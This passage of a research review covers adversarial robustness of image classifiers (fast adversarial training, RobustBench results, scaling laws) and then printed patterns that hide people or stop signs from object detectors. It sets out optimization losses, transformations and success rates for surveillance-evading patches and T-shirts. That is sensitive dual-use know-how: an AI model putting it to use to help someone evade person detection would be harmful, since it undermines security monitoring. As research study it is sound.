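Some fast methods save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI stores perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points for new attacks, as You and Lee describe. It reached 19.55% robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet but needed 18.57 gigabytes of GPU memory, four times as much as LIET. Other methods work well on one dataset but poorly on others. NuAT slightly outperformed LIET on CIFAR-10, with 50.10%, but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet. Someone with new data may therefore have to spend time trying several methods.

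### Lost accuracy on ordinary images

Papers on robust training usually report a model's clean accuracy but not the clean accuracy of the same network after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most useful comparisons are those where Bunzel found an ordinarily trained model with exactly the same architecture.

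| Dataset and budget | Models with an exact match | Average loss of clean accuracy | Most robust model on the leaderboard, clean | Same model, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 41 | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 10 | 14.0 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 30 | 8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bunzel also compared each model with the best ordinary classifier of any design, which raised the average losses to 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. These losses are larger partly because robustness researchers often use weaker architectures. The matched figure for ImageNet may be too low because Bunzel took some of the ordinary classifiers' accuracies from an older training recipe when a better one was available.

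All three leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that adjusts a network after training. As of July 2026, the leaderboard had no model newer than 2024, according to Bunzel. This could mean progress has stalled, or only that researchers have stopped submitting models.

The best robust ImageNet model is far ahead of those from 2019. At ε = 4, its accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than the free-trained 50-layer network of Shafahi and colleagues had on unaltered images. Its clean accuracy is also higher than that 2019 network reached with ordinary training. Ordinary models have improved since then too.

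With this improvement, a robust model becomes worthwhile when a smaller share of images is attacked. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 99.5% clean accuracy. If it gets every attacked image wrong, the best robust model classifies more images correctly once about 7% of images are attacked. For Free-8 in 2019, this threshold was about 16%, even though the ordinary model was weaker and the attack was PGD-20. For the best ImageNet models, at ε = 4, it is also about 16%.

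Training methods can also trade one kind of accuracy for the other. In Pan and Yao's tests, GAT, a fast method from 2020, did well on both measures on CIFAR-10, with 85.10% clean and 49.15% robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet it had the third-highest clean accuracy, 57.33%, but only 11.33% robust accuracy.

You and Lee proposed a loss function that makes this exchange explicit. Let $f(x)$ be the list of scores that the network gives to the classes, and let $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ be the change that an attack causes in those scores. The loss on the attacked image can never exceed

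$$L(f(x)) + \Delta^{\top} \nabla_f L(f(x)) + \frac{1}{4}\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the loss on the unaltered image, so lowering it improves clean accuracy. The second measures how far the attack moves the scores in a harmful direction, and the third penalizes any large movement. The factor of one quarter comes from a limit on how sharply the standard classification loss can curve as the scores change. The bound assumes the worst curvature everywhere, which can push the network too hard toward robustness late in training, so one version of the method starts with the bound and gradually shifts to the usual adversarial loss. According to You and Lee, it made existing fast methods more robust with little extra training time.

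### Larger networks and more data

Shafahi and colleagues made up for some of free training's weakness on ImageNet by using a larger network. Later results suggest that architecture can matter more than size. *Defense That Attacks* applied free training to 36 architectures on ImageNet at ε = 2. Under PGD-20, a ResNet with 25.6 million weights had 31.49% accuracy, and one with 60.4 million had 33.00%. A DenseNet with only 8.1 million weights did as well as the larger ResNet, with 33.33%.

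The training recipe can also matter more than model size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists AutoAttack results for ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images at ε = 4. Two groups each trained a Swin-B, a type of vision transformer with 87.8 million weights. One version reached 38.8% robust accuracy and the other 53.1%. The more robust version was also 3.8 points more accurate on unaltered images. Sampling error with 1,000 images can easily be a point or two, which is too small to explain the 14-point gap in robust accuracy.

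Extra training images have improved both clean and robust accuracy. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at the time trained without outside data, which had 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. The same research group's network of the same size, trained with additional images, reached 91.10% and 65.87%.

Researchers who lacked enough real images turned to image generators. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) tested which generated images help most. It sorted six million of them into ten groups by how easily a separate network could tell them from real ones. A classifier trained with the most realistic group was up to four points more robust than one trained with the least realistic.

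Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E'$ is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. In one fit, replacing the images from a good generator with hypothetical perfect ones lowered $E'$ from 0.56 to 0.48.

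The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computation, they trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation each time it runs.

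Their largest run used 500 million training samples and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. It reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, which was then a record. The current leader uses the same architecture with MeanSparse and reaches 75.28% robust accuracy, so adjusting a network after training can add robustness that the scaling formula doesn't account for.

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ operations. They estimated that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need roughly 3,000 years to do this much computation. Their short-range predictions are well supported, because networks designed using their formula beat the previous record. The prediction of a plateau is much less certain, because it extends the curve to nearly a billion times the computation of their largest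 run.

The method's slow training attack accounts for part of this computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained against PGD-10, which by their estimate makes each iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A fast method might remove most of that difference, and Pan and Yao's results suggest that it could do so with little loss of robustness. But they tested fast methods only on 18-layer networks without generated data, so it isn't clear that the result would hold for models of record size.

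### Do generated images inflate the scores?

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues argue that these large collections of generated images may be so similar to the test images that they give the network an unfair advantage. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A network trained on hundreds of millions of generated images could encounter something close to many of the test images, even if the generator was never trained on the test set.

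This similarity isn't necessarily a flaw, because a good generator produces new images from the same distribution as the test images, and a classifier that learns from them should also do better on new photographs of the same kind. The scaling results fit both explanations, since more realistic images would increase robustness either by teaching the classifier more or by resembling the test set more closely. Testing on newly collected images would help separate the two. If generated data helped less on those images, the leaderboard scores would be inflated.

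Pan and Yao banned outside and generated data from their benchmark partly for this reason, so their 50% on CIFAR-10 comes from a comparison of training methods under equal conditions. The leaderboard's 75% is the highest robustness anyone on it has achieved with any network, dataset or amount of computation.

### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in the 2018 paper *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of clean accuracy can be inherent in a task. In their example, each input has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and that the attacker cannot reverse, along with many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is right almost every time, but an attacker who can change each feature only slightly can make them all favor the wrong label.

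A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must usually trust the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. The attacker can then take an input whose strong feature is correct, reverse its weak features, and get the wrong answer. If the strong feature is right with probability $c$ and the classifier's clean error rate is $r$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\, r$$

With $c = 0.95$ and $r = 0.01$, the limit is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by four points. More data or computation would not remove this loss.

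Shafahi and Goldstein had studied an even more basic limit with Ronny Huang, Christoph Studer and Soheil Feizi in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). They represented an image as a point in a cube with one dimension for each pixel value. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, almost every point is close, relative to the cube's diagonal, to any region that fills at least half of the volume. If a classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the cube, the rest fills at least half, so almost every point is close to a point outside that class. If the images of that class are spread widely enough, most of them have adversarial examples, whatever classifier one uses.

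The argument is weaker when the images of a class occupy only a tiny part of the cube. This is true of real photographs, since nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like noise. Nobody knows exactly how concentrated each class is, so the theorem does not prove that a robust classifier for photographs is impossible. The theorem also addresses whether adversarial examples exist, while Tsipras and colleagues asked how much clean accuracy a classifier must give up to resist them.

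In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued against the claim that the trade-off is inherent. They found that in several standard datasets, images from different classes are separated by more than twice the usual perturbation budget. In principle, a classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on those images by changing its answer only in the gaps between classes. They attributed the trade-off seen in practice to training methods that fail to find such a classifier or do not generalize well enough.

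The gains from extra data partly support this reply. On the 2021 leaderboard, additional images raised clean accuracy by six points and robust accuracy by nine, which could not have happened if all of the loss were inherent. Bunzel still reports a loss of several points on every dataset, and those figures can't show how much of it better training would remove.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy may also stay below 100% because attacks can change what an image appears to show. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted what people could see. Some of the invalid images showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid cases, the model and most of the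 human testers chose the same wrong class.

If people would correctly classify every attacked image that the model got right, average human accuracy over the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau that the scaling formula predicts. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so those images account for part of its apparent weakness.

The human score may match the predicted plateau by coincidence. All three testers worked on the study, and the researchers chose the images because a network had failed on them. The attacks were aimed at the network, so 90% doesn't estimate how well people would resist attacks designed to fool them. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which makes it easier for a change of 8 levels to hide an object. Attacks on larger photographs may produce fewer invalid images.

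### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for a particular set of changes to its input. The free-trained ImageNet networks in *Defense That Attacks* lose accuracy quickly when those changes exceed ε = 2, the limit used in training.

| Network | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 60.59% | 45.33% | 31.49% | 20.56% | 13.21% | 8.15% |
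| ResNet-RS, 101 layers | 68.59% | 54.26% | 40.01% | 28.13% | 18.97% | 12.70% |

All the accuracy figures under attack were measured with PGD-20. Accuracy declines steadily as ε grows, with no sudden drop at the training budget, but little remains at ε = 5. At ε = 2, the smaller network had 31.49% accuracy, twelve points lower than Shafahi and colleagues reported for a 50-layer free-trained ResNet, even though their attack used more steps. The later study's training choices may explain the gap. It used smaller attack steps, left out the usual random cropping and flipping, and chose when to stop training based on the loss on unaltered images, which does not measure robustness.

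The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately, which makes it an $\ell_\infty$ limit. A budget can instead use an $\ell_2$ limit, which applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. RobustBench uses an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Each image has 3,072 values, so under this limit an attacker can change all of them by 2.3 levels or one by 127. At ε = 8, an attacker can change every value by 8 levels, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, but cannot change any value by more. Each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

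*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore ranks models separately for the two limits. Models do much worse when many attacks are combined. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that worst-case accuracy was below random guessing in a benchmark of 16 models under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths.

Many natural changes also exceed these budgets. Raising a picture's contrast by 10% around mid-grey moves a fairly bright pixel, at level 228, by ten levels. People can easily ignore such a change, and unlike an attack it isn't designed to exploit a network's weaknesses, so a small-budget test is a poor guide to how much harm it would do. RobustBench has a separate ranking for common corruptions such as noise and blur. Yin and colleagues found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that adversarial training helps with changes in fine detail,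 such as noise, but can make a network worse at handling broad changes such as fog and altered contrast.

### Robust models as sources of attacks

A robust model can also help an attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights. *Defense That Attacks* compared adversarial examples built on free-trained and ordinary ImageNet networks. It used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a free-trained version. The attack computes gradients on copies of the image at different brightness levels, which helps its perturbations transfer between architectures. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images at ε = 16, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

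| Model on which the attack was built | Accuracy of free-trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Free-trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Switching from an ordinary source to a robust one cut robust targets' accuracy by 35 points but ordinary targets' by only 6. Comparing robust targets with ordinary ones is less informative because they also differ in clean accuracy.

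*Defense That Attacks* attributes the result to the features the networks use. Plots for an ostrich image show that an ordinary network relied heavily on feather texture and parts of the background, while a robust one focused on the head, body and legs. If different robust networks learn similar object features, a perturbation that disrupts those features should fool many of them. This explanation is plausible, but a few plots do not show that the shared features cause the transfer.

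The attack's budget, ε = 16, was also eight times the one used in training. A perturbation that large, built on a robust network, may begin to change what the picture shows, so some targets may fail because the original label no longer clearly fits. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which adversarial images built on robust networks also fooled people more easily.

For robust targets, though, the pattern also appears at a smaller budget. Attacks at ε = 8, the budget used in training, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network far more when they were generated on a robust copy than on an ordinary one.

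## How a printed pattern suppresses a detector's output

The attacks in the free-training paper only have to change a classifier's single prediction for the whole picture, while the Maryland cloak has to prevent detection in every box where a detector might find the wearer.

### What a detector computes

A detector first passes the image through a network called the backbone, which produces a feature map. This is a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing that part of the image and its surroundings. At each cell, the detector considers several priors, which are candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes centred there. For each prior, it computes an objectness score and corrections that shift and stretch the box to fit the nearest object.

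*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of the detector YOLOv2 that divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. Each box comes with 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one gives the probability that it contains any object, and 80 give the probabilities of the classes the detector knows, such as person or stop sign.

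YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector because it predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network scores the priors only for whether they contain an object, and a second network then classifies the contents of the highest-scoring boxes. Both stages use the same feature map, which saves computation.

One person usually lies inside many overlapping priors, so the detector has to remove duplicates. It measures how much two boxes overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two boxes that are 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 16,000 of the 24,000 pixels they cover, so their overlap is two-thirds. After discarding boxes with scores below a threshold, the detector applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box that overlaps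 it by more than a set amount. It then repeats this with the remaining boxes, so a second person standing elsewhere also keeps a box.

### Why removing one box is not enough

Suppose four priors lie over the same person, with scores of 2, 0.3, −0.5 and −3, and the detector reports boxes with positive scores. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box that scored 2 and deletes the one that scored 0.3. If an attack lowers the top score from 2 to −2, the detector still reports the person, because non-maximum suppression no longer deletes the box that scored 0.3.

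Wu and colleagues use this point to explain why detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. Hundreds or thousands of priors can overlap one object, and an attack has to suppress all of them at once. If it suppressed each of 100 priors 99% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would hide the person only 37% of the time.

Real priors are far from independent because they share a backbone, and neighbouring ones depend on nearly the same features. A pattern that disrupts those features can therefore lower many scores together. Each cell's features also depend on a large part of the image, so a patch can affect boxes that extend well beyond it. Wu and colleagues cite DPatch, a 2018 attack that made detectors misclassify objects the patch did not touch. The cloak needs this effect because it covers only the torso but must suppress boxes around the whole body, while the face, hands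 and legs stay visible.

### The cloak's loss function

Wu and colleagues found their pattern by gradient descent, the method that trains networks. They kept the detector's weights fixed and changed only the pattern's pixels. Each round has five steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs of people and run the detector to find them.
2. Place a copy of the current pattern on each detected person, scaled to fit, with random changes in brightness, contrast, rotation, position and slant.
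3. Run the detector on the altered photographs and read the score of every prior.
4. Compute a loss from the scores, then work backward through the detector and the placement step to get a gradient for each pixel of the pattern.
5. Update the pixels to reduce the loss.

Write $P$ for the pattern, $I$ for a photograph, and $t$ for one random choice of the changes in step 2. $R_t(I, P)$ is the photograph with the pattern in place, and $S_i$ is the score of prior $i$. The loss is

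$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{t, I} \sum_i \max\big\{ S_i(R_t(I, P)) + 1,\; 0 \big\}^2$$

A score of −1 or lower adds nothing to this loss, and a higher score adds the square of its distance from −1. The four priors above contribute the following amounts.

| Score of the prior | Excess over −1 | Contribution to the loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.69 | 2.6 |
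| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −3 | None | 0 | 0 |

The slope is the rate at which the loss falls as the score falls. Squaring the excess makes the slope steepest for the strongest box, but the optimization also lowers the scores of the boxes at 0.3 and −0.5. Removing the top box reduces the loss from 10.94 to 1.94, and the optimization continues on the boxes that could replace it.

The cutoff is −1 rather than zero because a score just below zero could become positive when the light changes slightly. A score of −3 is already safe, so Wu and colleagues did not want to waste the pattern's limited capacity on lowering it further.

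Several earlier attacks minimized only the highest score in the image. They must still lower every box's score eventually, because once the top score falls below the second-highest, the second-highest becomes the target. But they work on one box at a time, so a change that lowers the top score can raise another without penalty until that one becomes the highest. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) found that minimizing the mean score on stop signs worked slightly better than minimizing the maximum. Using all the boxes seems to help, but an attack can succeed without doing so.

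The cloak's loss uses the scores from before non-maximum suppression, which avoids computing gradients through the sorting and deleting of boxes, abrupt operations that do not give a useful gradient. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) attacked the second stage of Faster R-CNN, which receives only the boxes that survive this selection. They therefore had to run the first stage, treat its surviving boxes as fixed, and compute the gradient for the second stage alone.

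Against a two-stage detector, the cloak attacks the first stage. If no box over the person scores well there, the second stage has nothing to classify as a person. The score $S_i$ measures objectness here, so chairs and dogs elsewhere in the photograph also add to the loss, although a pattern on a person can do little about them. For a one-stage detector, $S_i$ measures the strength of the "person" class.

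The full objective adds a small smoothness term:

$$\min_P \; L_{\text{obj}}(P) + \gamma \, TV(P)$$

$TV$, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The term is there because the placement step shrinks the pattern and skips many of its pixels. If a pattern 200 pixels wide shrinks to 40 on a distant person, linear interpolation uses at most 80 of its 200 columns, and the others get no gradient from that photograph. The term keeps skipped pixels close in value to their neighbours. Wu and colleagues set its weight low enough not to distort the pattern visibly.

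To fool detectors whose weights the attacker does not have, they also trained patterns against several detectors together. With $S_i^{(j)}$ as the score of prior $i$ in detector $j$, the ensemble loss is

$$L_{\text{ens}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{t, I} \sum_{i,j} \max\big\{ S_i^{(j)}(R_t(I, P)) + 1,\; 0 \big\}^2$$

A pattern that suppresses several detectors is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them, so it is more likely to work on a detector it was not trained on. The formula adds the detectors' losses without weighting them, so a detector with many high-scoring boxes can account for most of the total.

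### One pattern for many people and views

Someone wearing a printed shirt cannot change the pattern for each frame of a video, so Wu and colleagues wanted one pattern that would work for all people, scenes, views and detectors. Much of this generality comes from averaging the loss over photographs and over random changes to the pattern's appearance, shown in the formula as $\mathbb{E}_{t,I}$.

Anish Athalye and colleagues had introduced this technique for attacks on classifiers under the name Expectation over Transformation. Nobody can compute the average over every possible photograph and viewing condition, so each round estimates its gradient from $N$ random samples:

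$$\nabla_P \, \mathbb{E}_{t,I}\big[L\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_P \, L\big(R_{t_n}(I_n, P)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on one altered photograph. If a darker pixel helps at one angle and hurts at another, the two gradients largely cancel. Changes that help in most samples add up over many rounds. The transformations must be differentiable because the gradient has to pass back through them to reach the pattern.

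*Building Towards Invisible Cloak* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), from Tsinghua University, the University of Washington and Baidu, gives a rough measure of the benefit of averaging over rotations. The researchers digitally added stickers to 50 photographs of people and tested them on Tiny YOLO, a small and fast detector. The detector still found the person in 98% of the photographs when the sticker was optimized for a single view, and in 30% when the optimization averaged over small rotations in three dimensions. The two stickers also differed in how strongly the optimization favoured smooth patterns, so averaging may not account for the whole difference.

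Averaging prepares a pattern only for the kinds of change its designer includes. The min-max formula for adversarial training minimizes the worst loss within a set, but a pattern optimized by averaging can have a low average loss and still fail at particular angles.

The cloak's loss has no term that penalizes colours a printer can't reproduce, although some earlier attacks included one. It also has no term for fooling detectors trained on other datasets. Wu and colleagues chose their training photographs from COCO, a collection with a wide variety of scenes, and tested whether the patterns also fooled those detectors.

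### The dispute over stop signs

The idea of training one printed pattern over many images came from attacks on classifiers. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimized a round sticker to make a classifier answer "toaster" wherever the sticker appeared in a scene:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l} \big[ \log \Pr(\text{toaster} \mid A(p, x, l, t)) \big]$$

Here $A$ transforms the sticker $p$ by $t$ and places it on the image $x$ at location $l$. In one test, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

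Brown and colleagues believed that the sticker exploits how classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item, and the sticker is more prominent than any real object. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the sticker was and to detect everything else as usual. A patch that only attracts attention would therefore not hide a person standing behind it.

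In the same year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois questioned whether printed patterns could fool detectors at all. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they printed stop signs with perturbations made by several gradient attacks and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack similar to PGD. At a metre and a half, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. But the detector missed most signs at that distance anyway, which left little room for an attack to make a difference. Lu and colleagues had also not trained the perturbations to work at more than one distance.

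Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues had made printed stop signs that fooled a classifier from many positions. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the videos of those signs in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Both detectors recognized the printed signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues explained that the classifier received images cropped to the sign and resized. Careful cropping removes most of the effect of distance and some of the effect of angle, so the pattern always reaches the network in nearly the same form. Detectors place their boxes less accurately, so a pattern can appear at many positions and sizes within a box. Detectors can also use the sign's surroundings, which the cropping had removed. Lu and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence a pattern could fool a detector under such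 varied conditions, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

Two months later, three of the four researchers fooled both detectors themselves. They mapped gradients from the frames of several videos back onto a flat template of the sign and averaged them. Lu and colleagues found that a tiny change was enough for a single image, but a pattern that worked across a whole video had to be large and obvious. They printed three such patterns and drove past them. Two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The most extreme one was more effective, though poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

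Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed when the sign moved to a different place in the image. They fixed this by randomly moving and rotating the sign during the optimization, which minimized the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They also found that patterns with smoother colour transitions worked from further away, so their smoothness term served a different purpose from the cloak's.

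The researchers tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of stickers covering parts of it. They designed both to fool YOLOv2 and also tested them on Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
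| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

By mid-2018 it was clear that printed patterns could defeat detectors, although they worked less well outdoors and on a model they were not designed for. Faster R-CNN also detected a sign only at 80% confidence or higher, which made misses more likely than a lower threshold would have. Chen and colleagues had fooled Faster R-CNN using full knowledge of its weights. They averaged the loss over all the boxes that reached its second stage, and one of their signs made it detect a person in 87% of indoor test photographs.

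*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a more practical objection, that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down with far less effort and expertise than it takes to compute stickers. The objection is weaker for attacks on person detection, since someone hiding under a bag will attract attention.

### Patches that hide people

People are harder to hide from a detector than stop signs. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, note that people differ in clothing, skin colour, size and pose, appear in many settings, and look different from the front and the back. A stop sign is always a red octagon, and a designer can calculate exactly where on it a pattern will sit, but a human body has no such fixed spot.

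Yang and colleagues avoided much of this variety. They made each sticker from a single photograph of one person and attacked only Tiny YOLO, which predicts 98 boxes per image. They optimised the sticker to lower the highest person score among those boxes. When someone held up a laptop displaying the best sticker, the detector missed the person in 72% of indoor photographs. They used a screen because they expected printing to lose too much of the colour. In a digital test on 318 varied photographs of people from ImageNet, the detector missed 45%.

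Unexpectedly, stickers optimized beside the person worked better when moved onto the body than stickers optimized on the body from the start. Tiny YOLO detected nobody in the 50 test photographs with the first kind, but detected a person in 30% of them with the second. Yang and colleagues suggested that a sticker on the body hides part of the person during optimization, so it is trained less to suppress what the detector would normally detect. They tested this with only one original photograph.

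Thys and colleagues used many photographs and printed their patch on cardboard, which a person holds in front of their body. They attacked YOLOv2 and, like the Maryland group later, used the detector itself to locate people in the training images, so nobody had to label them by hand. They compared three scores that the patch might lower: the objectness of a box, the probability of the "person" class, and the product of the two. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv2 still found when the researchers digitally added each patch to new photographs.

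| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Trained to lower the class probability | 77.58% |
| Trained to lower the product | 39.31% |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The first figure is 100% by design, because Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own detections as the correct answers. The random patch shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the body. Lowering only the class probability had little more effect than the random patch.

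Patches trained to lower the class probability tended to make the detector assign the box another class instead of ignoring it. One patch trained to lower the product of class probability and objectness came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer poorly to a detector trained without teddy bears. Lowering objectness alone avoids this problem because the detector then discards the box whatever its class.

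The patch from Thys and colleagues worked less well off-centre, since the optimization had always placed it in the middle of the person. They filmed a printed version that seemed to work quite well, but did not measure how often it succeeded. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues measured success in print and tested many detectors, and their loss lowers the score of every box instead of only the highest-scoring one.

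### Allowing for cloth that bends

Cardboard stays flat, but a shirt wrinkles whenever its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, addressed this at about the same time as the Maryland group. They filmed people in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and tracked how its corners moved between frames. From these movements they fitted a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp that moves a point $p = (\phi, \psi)$ in each direction by

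$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1 \phi + a_2 \psi + \sum_i c_i \, U\big(\lVert \hat{p}_i - p \rVert\big) \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

The terms with $a$ shift, stretch and tilt the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bends around each tracked corner $\hat{p}_i$. While optimizing the pattern, Xu and colleagues applied such warps along with the usual changes of size, angle and light. For YOLOv2, they minimized the highest person score, as Thys and colleagues had done with objectness. For Faster R-CNN, they pushed every box toward the "background" class.

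The Maryland researchers measured attack success as the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer. For comparison, they used their own training videos to generate a pattern with Thys and colleagues' code, then printed it on a shirt.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
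| T-shirt, without modelled bending | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| T-shirt, with modelled bending | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Modelling the bends raised success by 20 points or more in every test. All the rates depend on a confidence threshold of 0.7, so a person can count as missed even if the detector gives their box a fairly strong score. Thys and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.4.

The shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from the camera's line of sight and four metres away. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees because part of the pattern was out of view. The success rate was 63% for someone running in place but 32% for someone sitting, whose posture hid more of the shirt. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues later treated sensitivity to viewing angle as the main weakness of earlier clothing.

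A shirt made for one detector rarely fooled the other, with success rates of 10% to 13% in digital tests. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a pattern against both. Instead of simply adding the losses, they gave each detector a weight and let an inner maximization choose the weights:

$$\min_P \; \max_{w} \; \sum_j w_j L_j(P) - \frac{\rho}{2} \Big\lVert w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{N} \Big\rVert_2^2$$

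Here $L_j$ is the average loss for detector $j$, $N$ is the number of detectors, and the weights $w_j$ are positive or zero and add up to one. The maximization shifts weight toward the detector that the pattern fools least, while the last term, with strength $\rho$, keeps the weights closer to equal. The full objective also keeps a smoothness term, omitted here. Compared with equal weights, this method raised digital success against Faster R-CNN from 32% to 47% and lowered it against YOLOv2 from 60% to 53%. An attacker who doesn't know which of the two detectors a camera uses would probably accept that tradeoff.

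Wu and colleagues also tried thin-plate splines, but these made the cloak less effective. They suspected that the extra distortion made the pattern too hard to optimize, because patterns trained with it also did worse in digital tests, which involved no cloth. Xu and colleagues took their warps from real cloth in 40 short videos of four scenes, while Wu and colleagues applied random crumpling to patterns on thousands of unrelated photographs. Realistic bends on a few scenes may be easier to learn than arbitrary ones on many, but neither group tested the other's warps on its own data.

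## How well the patterns worked on screen, on paper and on clothing

Wu and colleagues tested their patterns first by adding them to photographs by computer, then by printing them on posters, small paper cut-outs and finally clothing. The patterns worked on screen against every detector the researchers tried. Results for the printed patterns varied widely, depending on the detector and how success was measured.

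### Two measures that can disagree

With a lower confidence threshold, a detector finds more people but also reports more wrong boxes. Recall is the share of people the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. A box usually counts as right if it overlaps the person's true box by at least half.

Average precision, or AP, combines precision and recall over all thresholds:

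$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\, dr$$

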